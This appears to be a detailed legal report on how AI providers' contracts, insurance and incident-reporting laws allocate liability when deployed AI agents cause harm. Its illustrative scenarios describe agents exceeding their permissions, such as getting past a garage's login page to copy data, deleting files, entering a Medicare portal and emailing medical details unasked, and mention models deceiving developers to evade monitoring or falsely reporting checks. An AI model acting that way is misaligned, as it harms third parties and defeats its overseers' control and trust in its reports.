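| Provider | Whose output it covers | What the customer must do about safeguards | Knowledge or conduct that ends the cover |
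|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | API; ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare | Use relevant citation, filtering and safety features | Knew or should have known that the output infringed or was likely to |
| Anthropic | Its paid services | No separate condition | Knows or reasonably should know that its use infringes |
| Google Cloud | Listed services, mostly Google's own models | Use tools such as source citations (2023 announcement) | Intends to infringe (2023 announcement); keeps using output after a rightsholder's notice |
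| Microsoft | "Covered Products" | Leave safety systems alone; for configurable products, add published safeguards | Knows or should know that the output is likely to infringe |
| AWS | Listed services, mostly Amazon's own models | Enable available filters and follow instructions | Knows or reasonably should know that the output may infringe |

The promises are valuable within their scope. OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS do not cap what they will pay under them. OpenAI has also agreed not to materially reduce its promise to an existing customer without that customer's written consent.

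The indemnities don't cover every product. OpenAI's service terms don't indemnify ChatGPT Business customers for output. Claude is on neither Google's nor Amazon's list of covered products, and AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* says that other companies' models may come under the seller's own terms. A vendor that uses Claude through Bedrock would therefore look to Anthropic for indemnity.

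Microsoft removed Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, from the Covered Products in June 2026, according to the licensing consultancy SAMexpert. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) does not mention the removal, but it records that Microsoft "clarified" the definition of a Covered Product on 1 August. The new definition refers to "any Copilot", which may or may not include Copilot Studio.

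By contrast, AWS extended its indemnity in August to its Security Agent and its DevOps Agent, which helps run customers' software, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). But the indemnity still covers only claims that output infringes someone's rights. If the DevOps Agent took a customer's website offline, the customer could not recover the losses under the indemnity.

These promises also protect only the provider's own customer. An insurer that buys claims software from a vendor can get protection only from the vendor, and only if their contract provides for it.

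### How customers lose the cover

OpenAI refuses to pay if the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" a relevant safety feature. AWS similarly does not cover customers who fail to enable available filters. An omission is enough in both cases, so a customer could lose its protection because its engineers never heard about a new citation tool.

AWS also requires customers to keep enough records to show that they qualify. A business that stores no prompts or outputs, perhaps because it promised its clients not to, may be unable to show this.

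OpenAI's indemnity excludes output that anyone has "modified, transformed, or used in combination with" other companies' products. This is a problem for its customers because few businesses publish a model's text unchanged. Suppose a clerk at an insurer corrects the spelling in a leaflet written by a model, and a publisher then complains that the leaflet copies its pages. OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applies, even though the complaint has nothing to do with the spelling. Anthropic excludes claims only to the extent that they arise from the customer's changes, so the spelling corrections would not matter.

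The words about combination are even harder to apply to API customers, who buy access to build the model into their own products. Read literally, OpenAI's exclusion would deny cover to almost all of them. An arbitrator would probably read it more narrowly, for instance as applying only if the combination caused the infringement, which Anthropic's wording already requires. AWS's exclusions for output do not mention combinations, and a customer that has fine-tuned an Amazon model loses cover only if the infringement would not have happened without the fine-tuning.

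Beta services generally carry no indemnity. OpenAI and Anthropic exclude them, and AWS covers only generally available features. Synthedia's *Google Adds Broad Generative AI Indemnity* quotes a Google clause that excludes products before general release. A Google clause in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples* also excludes free use and use paid for with credits, so a start-up running on Google's promotional credits may have no indemnity.

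### Microsoft's required mitigations

Microsoft makes payment depend on specific safeguards that it can check, which is rare in these contracts. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* applies to Azure OpenAI and other products whose safety systems the customer can configure. To keep the cover, a customer needs:

- a standing instruction that directs the model to avoid copyright infringement
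- tests for copied material, with a report that the customer keeps and gives to Microsoft if it makes a claim
- for Azure OpenAI tools that write text or code, filters that detect protected material and attempts to jailbreak the model

The text filter must block protected material. For code, the customer may have the filter flag protected material instead, but must then comply with any licence that the filter cites. Some customers save time by running the filter after delivering the output, but Microsoft won't cover text that the filter flags after a user has received it.

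A customer that asks Microsoft to defend it must show that it had all the required safeguards in place. Leaving the default settings unchanged is not enough, according to SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026). Customers have six months to adopt a new safeguard for an existing product, but requirements for a new model can apply from launch. Products with fixed safety systems, including some Copilots, are exempt from these requirements.

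The jailbreak filter helps prevent copying, but it would also apply to a claimant who tried to manipulate the insurer's claims software, so Microsoft has given the vendor a financial reason to keep a general safeguard switched on. The strength of that incentive depends on how much the vendor fears a copyright suit. Software that only sorts claims into categories probably needs no filter to qualify, and its vendor has little to fear from publishers anyway.

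The testing requirement also gives customers a reason to look for faults. A customer whose tests show significant, continuing reproduction of other people's work has to deal with it, but does not lose cover just by finding it.

### When knowing about a fault costs money

The exclusions for knowledge can work against that incentive, because evidence that a customer tested carefully may also be evidence that it knew about the problem. They still have a sensible purpose, since a business should not be able to knowingly publish a copied book and make its AI provider pay.

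Suppose the vendor tests 1,000 leaflets and finds that three contain passages from a published guide. It deletes the three, writes a report and continues to use the model. A year later, the publisher sues over a different leaflet. The provider could use the report to argue that the vendor knew its software copied published text. A vendor that had never tested would have no such report for the provider to use.

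The outcome may depend on whether the contract says "likely" or "may". OpenAI and Microsoft ask whether the output was "likely" to infringe. At a rate of three in 1,000, any particular leaflet probably does not infringe, so the vendor should keep its cover unless it had reason to suspect the one in dispute. AWS excludes output that the customer knows or should know "may" infringe. A known rate of three in 1,000 arguably meets that lower test for every leaflet the software writes.

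Ignorance is not a complete defence, because all four providers whose current terms use a knowledge test also count what the customer should have known. A provider could argue that any reasonable vendor would have tested. That argument is strong where testing is normal practice, but if few vendors test, one that does takes on a risk that its competitors avoid.

Customers have no indemnity to lose when a model misbehaves, but knowing about the misbehaviour can still expose them to greater liability. OpenAI's liability cap does not apply to gross negligence, meaning an extreme failure to take care. A company that knew its agent was deleting files and left it running would be easier to accuse of gross negligence than one that had not noticed. The exception applies to both OpenAI and its customers, so both have a reason to be cautious about what they put in writing.

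### What customers promise in return

Customers often promise providers more protection from claims than they receive in return. AWS (2026) requires customers to pay for third-party claims about their use of its services, whatever the subject. If such a claim leads to a demand for evidence from AWS, the customer also pays for the time AWS staff spend responding, at AWS's hourly rates.

OpenAI's customers must indemnify it for claims related to their applications or content, which includes the model's output. If the motorist sued OpenAI over an email that the vendor's software sent, the vendor would have to pay for OpenAI's defence and any damages, even if the vendor had broken no rule. The vendor would also have sole control of the defence, so a small software company could have to hire lawyers to defend a model whose workings it cannot inspect.

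The vendor might be able to resist paying if OpenAI's own negligence caused the harm. California courts generally require clear wording before they make one company pay for another's active negligence, and OpenAI's clause does not mention negligence.

Microsoft's "High-Risk Use" clause covers any use in which a failure could cause death, serious injury, or physical or environmental damage. Customers must pay for claims arising from such use, including claims that Microsoft designed the service negligently, and no liability cap applies. An AI agent that approves urgent surgery for a health insurer could well qualify as high-risk use.

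Anthropic asks its customers for a narrower indemnity, which covers claims related to their inputs or other data, and use that breaks Anthropic's usage policy, its service-specific terms or its restrictions on things like reverse engineering. A vendor that followed the rules would not owe Anthropic anything just because Claude wrote a harmful email. Anthropic could argue that the claim was related to an input, because the software had sent Claude the motorist's file, but every output starts with an input, so that reading would make the clause's other limits almost pointless.

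Google Cloud's customers give an indemnity too. Google changed it in October to include breaches involving AI agents, according to ConductAtlas (2026).

Terms for open-weight models can also require the customer to indemnify the developer. Under model terms that Microsoft publishes, a customer that uses Meta's Llama models through Microsoft's cloud must indemnify Meta, even though Microsoft hosts the models.

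OpenAI's terms can require OpenAI and the customer to defend each other against claims over the same infringing output. The order of precedence among OpenAI's contract documents resolves this conflict in the customer's favour. Microsoft's terms address it explicitly by releasing customers who meet the conditions of its copyright commitment from their duty to defend Microsoft against the claim.

### Warranties, excluded losses and caps

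To recover a loss that no indemnity covers, a customer usually has to show that the provider broke a promise. AWS and Anthropic promise almost nothing about how their services perform. OpenAI disclaims responsibility for output, so a vendor relying on OpenAI's warranty would have a stronger claim if a documented feature failed than if the model gave a bad answer.

A customer may recover little even when the vendor clearly breaches a warranty. In its April 2025 *Enterprise Customer Agreement*, Grok maker xAI gives a warranty similar to OpenAI's. If xAI breaches it, the customer's only remedy is a correction or workaround or, if neither is practicable, the right to end the contract and get a refund of unused prepaid fees. This limit applies however much the fault cost the customer.

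Customers who hire the provider's own staff to build an agent may get no warranty on the result either. SAMexpert reported that under Microsoft's standard terms since August 2026, everything its consultants provide comes "as is", including work the customer paid for. Microsoft still promises that the consultants will work professionally.

A customer that can prove a breach must also show that its type of loss is recoverable. Lawyers distinguish direct losses, which follow naturally from the failure, from consequential losses, which depend more on the customer's circumstances. If an AI agent deletes a company's files, the cost of restoring them would normally be a direct loss, while the profit from a contract the company lost as a result would usually be consequential.

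OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS all exclude liability for consequential losses, though OpenAI makes exceptions, including for gross negligence and breaches of its security commitments. Lawyers often argue about whether a loss is direct or consequential, because the boundary is uncertain. AWS's terms leave less room for dispute because they exclude lost profits of either kind. They also exclude the value of the customer's content, which would make it difficult to claim for deleted files.

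The liability cap then limits any remaining liability. AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic all set the cap at twelve months' fees, but AWS counts only payments for the service that caused the liability. Because all three caps depend on past payments, new customers have much less protection than their annual budget suggests. A business that pays $50,000 a month and suffers a loss after two months has a cap of about $100,000.

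OpenAI's liability cap does not apply to gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities or fees the customer owes. Anthropic makes an exception only for indemnities. However, California law governs Anthropic's contract with most customers, and the state's supreme court held in 2025 that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury.

The caps also differ in the kinds of claim they cover. Anthropic's cap expressly includes negligence and product liability claims between the parties. OpenAI limits liability "under the Agreement", so a customer could argue that a negligence claim falls outside the cap. That argument would be hard to win, because courts are often reluctant to let one business use negligence law to recover purely financial losses that its contract already allocates.

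Some exceptions to liability caps expose customers who look for faults in a model to larger claims. xAI removes the cap for breaches of its use restrictions, which include a ban on tools that "probe, scan or attempt to penetrate or benchmark" its services. A customer that tested a model without permission could therefore face a claim larger than the cap if xAI showed that the test caused a direct loss of that size.

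For beta services, Anthropic limits its liability to $1,000 or the previous twelve months' fees, whichever is less, while OpenAI accepts no liability. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot API Terms* offer a preview "with all faults" and leave the risk with customers.

### A $6 million failure

Suppose a customer has paid its provider $600,000 over the past year. A fault in its agent costs the customer $4 million and a third party $2 million. The third party sues the customer and recovers the full $2 million. The case doesn't involve intellectual property, and neither company was grossly negligent.

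The table shows the most that the provider would owe if the customer could also prove that the provider broke the contract. This is a generous assumption, particularly with Anthropic.

| Situation | Most the provider pays | Least the customer bears |
|---|---|---|
| All of the customer's $4 million is direct loss | $600,000 | $5.4 million |
| $300,000 is direct and $3.7 million is consequential | $300,000 | $5.7 million |
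| The service was an Anthropic beta | $1,000 | $5,999,000 |
| The service was an OpenAI beta | Nothing | $6 million |

In the first situation, the customer could also try to claim the $2 million it paid the outsider, but the same cap covers both amounts. The second row applies only if an arbitrator treats the payment to the outsider as a consequential loss. If the arbitrator treated it as a direct loss, the customer could again recover up to $600,000.

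If the outsider sued the provider instead, the customer's share could be smaller, depending on the provider's terms. Under OpenAI's terms, the customer would probably have to reimburse the $2 million and pay the legal costs, with no cap on either. If the provider were Anthropic and the customer had followed Anthropic's rules, Anthropic might have to pay the $2 million itself. With the $600,000 from the first row, Anthropic's share would then be $2.6 million and the customer's $3.4 million.

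Providers have a reasonable argument for capping their liability. A provider that earns $600,000 from a customer can't cover unlimited losses at that price, and it often doesn't know whether the customer is using the model to write leaflets or to assist in surgery. A cap also keeps prices down for customers whose work carries little risk.

But fees depend on how much a customer uses a model, while the harm depends on what the model controls. An agent that approves ten large bank transfers a day generates very little in fees, so the customer with the most to lose may have one of the lowest liability caps. The provider also bears the same small share of the loss whether the customer set the agent up badly or the model was defective.

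### What an outsider can still claim

A liability cap binds only the companies that agreed to it. xAI's customers agree that xAI isn't liable for harm that output causes to "any third party", but a third party who hasn't agreed to this can still sue.

The business that used the agent will often be the easiest to sue. The outsider has to show that the business was careless, for example because it let an agent send medical details without any check on the address. Businesses have had little success blaming the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The passenger was the airline's customer, so the case is only a partial guide to an outsider's rights. Since January 2026, a California statute has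 prevented companies that develop or use AI from defending a claim by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

A negligence claim against the provider is harder. The outsider must show that the provider owed them a duty of care and that a reasonable developer would have prevented the fault. The provider holds most of the evidence about how the model behaves, although a court can order the provider to hand it over.

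Under strict product liability, a claimant must prove that a defective product caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about the Character.AI chatbot app to proceed in a lawsuit over a teenager's death. That ruling came before trial and concerned a consumer app, so it offers little guidance on a model that reaches the public through a vendor's claims software.

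The outsider's chance of recovering money depends as much on the type of loss as on whom they sue. American negligence and product liability law generally does not compensate people for purely financial losses. The outsider therefore has a much better claim if the $2 million in the example is the cost of treating an injury than if it is lost profit from a cancelled order.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Individuals can claim for death, injury, damaged property, and the loss of data that they did not use for work. They do not have to prove fault, and no contract can exclude the liability. Companies can't claim under the directive, and neither can people who lose only money, such as a motorist whose insurance claim an AI agent wrongly rejected.

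An outsider who wins a lawsuit can also collect only what the defendant or its insurer can pay. A small vendor with $600,000 a year to spend on AI may not have $2 million for damages, and if it is uninsured, the outsider would bear the rest of the loss.

### What insurance covers

Most traditional business insurance policies did not mention AI, so a policy that covered harm from a clerk's careless letter might also have covered harm from a letter written by a model. Some insurers have started to remove that cover. In January 2026, Verisk, whose ISO unit drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes injury, property damage and claims such as defamation arising out of generative AI. A narrower one, CG 40 48, does not exclude physical injury or property damage.

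The insurer W. R. Berkley went further with an "absolute" AI exclusion for professional liability and directors' policies. It applies to claims based on anyone's use, development or deployment of AI, which could include a vendor's model that the insured company did not know about. A customer has to read its policy to find out whether it contains either kind of exclusion.

Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian company that assesses AI systems, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses that occur when a model performs worse than expected. The insurer needs to know how well the model worked at the start, so this kind of policy gives the customer a reason to measure performance. It is better suited to a claims tool whose accuracy gradually falls than to one that has always sent an unrequested email once in every 20,000 claims.

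In the $6 million example, liability insurance could pay the outsider's $2 million if no exclusion applied. It would not normally pay the customer's own $4 million, because liability policies cover what a business owes to others. Cyber insurance often covers a company's own losses, but many policies require a security failure or a system outage. An agent that uses valid permissions to delete files may cause neither.

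Knowing about a fault can also affect a vendor's insurance. Insurance applicants generally have to disclose faults that could lead to a claim, and many liability policies exclude claims arising from circumstances the policyholder knew about before the policy began. A vendor that discovers a fault in its agent in March and renews its insurance in April may therefore have to pay more or lose cover for that fault.

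## Duties that law and public buyers add

Some laws require companies to report AI incidents regardless of their contracts, and a few require specific contract terms. Most of the reports go to governments. Public buyers have also obtained terms that differ from the published ones. Since October 2026, the US government has had a standard clause requiring notice when a model gets materially worse.

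### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers companies that sell AI in the EU, wherever they are based, and businesses in the EU that use it. Its most detailed rules are for "high-risk" systems, which it defines partly by a list of uses such as hiring, credit scoring and pricing life or health insurance. Deciding car accident claims isn't on the list, so the vendor's claims software is probably not high-risk, although a tool from the same vendor that priced health insurance would be.

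For that pricing tool, the vendor is what the Act calls the provider, the insurer is the deployer, and Anthropic is a supplier to the vendor. Four provisions would then matter:

- **Article 25(4)** requires the vendor and Anthropic to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the vendor needs to comply with the Act.
- **Article 26(5)** requires the insurer to monitor the tool. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the vendor, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. If normal use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must report this and stop using the tool.
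- **Article 72** requires the vendor to collect and analyse data on how the tool performs for as long as it is in use.
- **Article 73** requires the vendor to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened, within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

A serious incident is a malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It can also be a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A pricing tool that unlawfully charged disabled people more could cause a serious incident without injuring anyone.

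These rules would require the insurer to give the vendor some safety feedback that would otherwise be voluntary. Article 25(4) covers what the vendor needs from Anthropic, and doesn't require the vendor to pass the insurer's report on to Anthropic, which may be the only company able to fix the fault. The written agreement could include such a duty, but the Act leaves that to the parties.

The EU has postponed most of these duties. A 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the main high-risk rules, including Articles 25 and 26, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Articles 72 and 73, which are in a different chapter, began to apply in August 2026, but they cover only high-risk systems, so they have little to apply to until the rules that classify systems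 as high-risk take effect.

The delay also affects Article 20, the closest the Act comes to giving customers a right to hear about faults. It requires a vendor that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act's requirements to correct the system and inform the businesses using it. An insurer, for example, would learn of a fault the vendor found at another insurer.

### What the Act already requires of model makers

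Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses systemic risk. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

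The Act sets no deadline in days for these reports, but a voluntary code of practice does. Under the code, a company has two days to make a first report of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all signed the code in 2025.

Article 55 also covers open-weight models above the threshold. Their developers would have to learn of most incidents from users or the press, and would have little to report if they heard nothing.

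It is less clear how far Article 55 applies inside a laboratory. The Act generally exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The Act might therefore not have covered an internal agent like the one that entered the Medicare portal, even if the website had been European.

Article 53 of the Act now requires makers of general-purpose models to give businesses that build on them up-to-date documentation of the models' capabilities and limitations. The vendor could use this to argue that Anthropic should document a known tendency to send unrequested emails. The insurer, which only uses the finished software, has no right to this documentation. Article 53 also doesn't require warnings, so Anthropic might comply by adding a sentence deep in a manual.

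### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This threshold is ten times the EU's, and a smaller model can fall below it even if it does great harm.

A developer has to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four things count as critical safety incidents:

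- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their theft or alteration, if it results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

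The fourth covers misbehaviour even when nobody is hurt, but only if the model deceives its developer. It doesn't cover deception of customers, such as a model falsely telling an insurer's clerk that it has checked a document.

Almost everything else in the insurance example falls far below these thresholds. An agent could email strangers the medical details of every motorist in California without causing a critical safety incident. The Medicare breach probably would not have qualified either, because it injured nobody.

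New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses much the same definition of an incident but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to lead enforcement, according to a news item published with Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

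Illinois's SB 315, also effective on 1 January 2027, follows the same model of published safety frameworks and reports to the state. It goes further by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, a first for a state law according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

These laws address disasters, and their narrow definitions keep officials from being overwhelmed by trivial reports, but they do little for customers. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. From 2027, its Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymous, aggregated annual summary, which an insurer couldn't use to find out whether its own model was involved. However, the state must give the public a way to report critical safety incidents, so the vendor or the motorist can report to someone other than the provider.

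### Financial rules that dictate contract terms

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. Like most incident laws, it regulates what companies do after something goes wrong, but it also regulates what their contracts with technology suppliers contain. Its definition of technology services is broad enough to include a hosted AI model.

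Article 30 sets the terms. Every such contract must oblige the supplier to help when an incident affects the service, either free of charge or at a price agreed in advance. It must also require the supplier to cooperate with the financial company's regulators. If the service supports a "critical or important" function, which claims handling at an insurer may well be, the contract must add:

- precise performance targets
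- notice of any development that might materially affect the supplier's ability to provide the service
- a right for the insurer to monitor the supplier's performance, including access, inspection and audit
- a plan for leaving the supplier

If the standard terms lacked these provisions, an EU insurer could not properly use a critical service on those terms alone. OpenAI's data processing addendum allows inspections only to check how OpenAI handles personal data, and no more than once a year. By contrast, DORA's audit right concerns the service itself, so it could extend to how often a model makes particular mistakes.

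If the insurer buys from a vendor, though, it must bring its contract with that vendor into compliance. The contract has to set conditions for subcontracting, and the vendor will need matching promises from Anthropic to keep its promises to the insurer. A small vendor may not get them, and then has to choose between losing the insurer's business and promising more than it can deliver.

DORA also requires the insurer to notify its regulator of a major technology incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. If the incident affects its clients' financial interests, the insurer must also tell them without undue delay. This is one of the few rules that require notice to people outside government, but it doesn't cover a motorist hit by one of the insurer's clients, because the motorist is not a client. DORA also defines an incident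 as an unplanned event that "compromises the security" of network and information systems, so an agent that misuses valid permissions may not cause one. The contracts' definitions of a data breach raise the same difficulty.

### Who has to be told

The GDPR comes closest to protecting the motorist. The company that decides how to use personal data, normally the insurer here, must report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected.

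The GDPR also defines a breach as a breach of security, but regulators interpret the phrase broadly. The European Data Protection Board, made up of the national regulators, lists sensitive data emailed to the wrong people by mistake among its published examples of breaches. An insurer whose agent sent a motorist's medical details to a stranger would be unwise to keep quiet just because nobody had hacked anything. The vendor could cite the same guidance when arguing about the nearly identical definition in OpenAI's addendum.

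| Rule | Who must report | Who must be told | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Makers of the largest general-purpose models | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | In force |
| AI Act, Article 26(5) | Businesses using high-risk systems | The system's provider; any importer or distributor; authorities | Postponed |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National authorities | Little effect until the high-risk rules apply |
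| SB 53 | Frontier developers | California's Office of Emergency Services | In force |
| RAISE Act | Frontier developers | New York's Department of Financial Services | From 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 | Frontier developers | The state of Illinois | From 1 January 2027 |
| DORA, Article 19 | Financial companies | Regulator; clients whose financial interests are affected | In force |
| GDPR, Articles 33 and 34 | Companies that control personal data | Regulator; people at high risk | In force |

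None of the laws written specifically for AI requires a company to tell an outsider about an incident. The two laws that can require notice to private individuals are older, general laws on technology failures and personal data. Neither requires a model maker to warn all its customers about a fault.

### What US government buyers get from providers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have a version of their terms for resale to US public bodies. Comparing these versions with the standard terms helps show which clauses providers are willing to change.

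| Subject | OpenAI (approved April 2026) | Anthropic (2025) | Google (undated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about performance | Matches the documentation, as in the standard terms | Adds a promise tied to the model card | Works largely as its written materials describe, for 60 days |
| Customer's duty to cover claims against the provider | Removed, but the customer gives a warranty instead | Does not bind federal agencies | Applies only where the law allows |
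| Changes during the contract | Material changes need both signatures | New usage policy generally waits for the next order | Most amendments need the customer's and reseller's signatures |
| Injury or death | No cap if OpenAI was negligent | No cap if Anthropic was grossly negligent or acted wilfully | No cap if Google was negligent |
| Duty to report model misbehaviour | None | None | None in the general terms |

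Agencies gain the most in control over changes. A private customer that objects to reduced functionality can only terminate, but in OpenAI's government version, no "material reduction in Services" takes effect until an authorised official agrees. An agency's right to terminate over weaker security also runs from the day it learns of the change, not the day it happened.

OpenAI promises to notify agencies of data breaches within 72 hours, while its standard addendum gives no specific deadline. This is an improvement, but the limit is still longer than the 48 hours in Anthropic's standard addendum.

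OpenAI had little choice but to remove the customer's indemnity, because US law generally prevents federal agencies from promising to pay open-ended sums that Congress has not approved. In place of the indemnity, the agency warrants that its applications "will not give rise to any third-party claims" against OpenAI, which nobody can really guarantee. If a citizen sued OpenAI over an email that an agency's software had sent, OpenAI could argue that the agency had broken its warranty. The agency would still be better off than a private customer, because the claim would go through the government's disputes procedure and the liability cap would normally apply to it.

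Anthropic gives agencies a warranty that relates more directly to misbehaviour and has no equivalent in the standard terms. It promises that its services "have been developed and are intended to operate" in accordance with their model cards, which describe each model's behaviour. But a model can misbehave without breaching this warranty, because the warranty covers only what Anthropic intended. And if the card discloses that the model sometimes takes actions nobody asked for, an unrequested email would be in accordance with the card. This does at least give Anthropic a reason to be candid in its model cards.

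These terms may now have few users, because in early 2026 the federal government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) refers to the government's "very public breakup" with the company.

A Google customer that wants protection from a lawsuit must report any allegation that preceded the lawsuit, so a letter of complaint matters under Google's agreement, unlike under OpenAI's. Google also lets customers state publicly that they are its customers, so an agency warning others about a Google model would not face the argument over publicity that could arise under OpenAI's terms.

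Agencies using the version of OpenAI's API that meets federal cloud-security rules must run a moderation tool and notify OpenAI of "notable spikes on high severity abuse". They must also have a person review AI-written code before it goes live. These monitoring and reporting duties are firmer than those of most private customers, but the reporting duty covers only abuse by users. If an agency's own AI agent deleted its files, the agency would not have to tell OpenAI, and OpenAI would not have to tell other agencies.

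### The GSA's AI clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) has not only adjusted vendors' forms but also written its own clause. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was meant to apply to every contract for AI capabilities. After industry objected, the GSA narrowed the clause in June and again before issuing the final text in the autumn.

The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a "class deviation", a departure from the GSA's normal purchasing rules. It remains policy until the agency withdraws it or makes a formal rule. Officials can also add it to existing contracts. The GSA planned to include it in a 6 November update to its main purchasing schedule, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. Where the clause applies, it overrides conflicting terms of service, including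 any that an official accepts by clicking.

It covers purchases in which a large language model is a material feature and handles government data. Contractors that use AI only inside their own business are exempt. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, described several terms that private customers lack:

- The contractor has seven calendar days to report a material change that materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or makes the model's output less accurate or truthful.
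- The government may run automated tests of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses.
- The government may suspend its use of the model at any time.
- If the government ends the contract because of the contractor's failings, the contractor may have to pay for removing the system, up to 25% of the value of the affected order.

An agency with the testing right in its contract could run a safety test without first working out whether OpenAI's ban on bypassing safeguards has an exception.

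The seven-day notice is the closest any of these documents comes to a duty to warn a customer about a model's behaviour, but it applies only when something changes. The contractor has to report an update that makes an agent more likely to exceed its instructions, but arguably doesn't have to report a discovery that the agent has been exceeding them since the day of purchase, because nothing has changed.

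Contractors must also tell the contracting officer within 72 hours about a material violation of the clause. An agent's leak of government data would probably count as one, since protecting that data is the clause's main purpose. The June draft separately required contractors to report incidents affecting government data within 72 hours and then send daily updates, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). An agency that wants this duty should check that the final wording in its contract includes it.

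All of these duties can be hard to meet because the contractor is often a reseller, which may not know that OpenAI has changed a model. Trade groups raised this problem in the summer. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), for example, objected that most contractors cannot control what the model's provider does. The GSA's answer is to make contractors pass the clause down to subcontractors that handle government data. This should work if the providers accept it. A reseller that depends on one provider's models has little power to insist, but the provider loses federal sales if it refuses.

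Private customers benefit only indirectly. A provider that has a process for telling the government about weaker guardrails could tell everyone else with little extra work, but the clause doesn't require it to. If someone requests the notices under freedom of information law, OpenAI's government terms give it a chance to object before an agency releases the company's confidential information.

### The EU's model clauses

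European public bodies can use model clauses for buying AI, which a group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission updated in March 2025. The clauses have a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. Both are voluntary and leave matters such as price and liability to the contract the buyer attaches them to.

The full version turns many of the AI Act's requirements into promises to the buyer. The supplier must run a risk management system throughout the contract, build in automatic logs and allow audits. If it has reason to think the system no longer meets the clauses, it must immediately correct the problem and inform the public body. Unlike the GSA's seven-day notice, this duty does not depend on a change, so it would cover a fault present from the start.

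The postponement of the high-risk rules makes these clauses more useful, because a city that signs them now can get by contract what the Act won't require until December 2027. But it is difficult to get a large provider to sign them, because they suit a supplier that builds a system for one public body better than a company that sells the same model to thousands of customers. A city that needs a popular model may have to buy it from a vendor willing to make promises that the model's maker has not made.

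### The agent on the garage's website

Suppose the agent that gets past the garage's login page copies a price list, and the insurer notices the next day.

In California or New York, state law would not require a report, because nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. In the EU, Article 55 would probably not require one either. Looking at a price list does not seriously harm property, and a break-in at one garage is unlikely to count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the code of practice. Articles 26 and 73 would not apply even after 2027 if the claims software isn't high-risk. DORA covers the insurer's own systems and services, which kept working normally.

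If the agent also copies the garage's customer list, the model's maker might then have to report the event to the AI Office, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. That duty would apply only if the maker knew about the event, and the insurer has no clear duty to tell the maker. Under the GDPR, the garage would have to assess the breach and perhaps notify its regulator and customers. But its 72 hours to notify the regulator start only when it becomes aware of the breach, and the law doesn't require anyone else to inform it.

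Another part of the GDPR might incidentally bring the matter to light. A company that gets personal data from a source other than the person concerned generally has to tell that person within a month that it has the data and where it came from. The insurer could therefore have to write to the garage's customers if it kept the list, though it would have a good argument that it didn't need to if it deleted the list at once.

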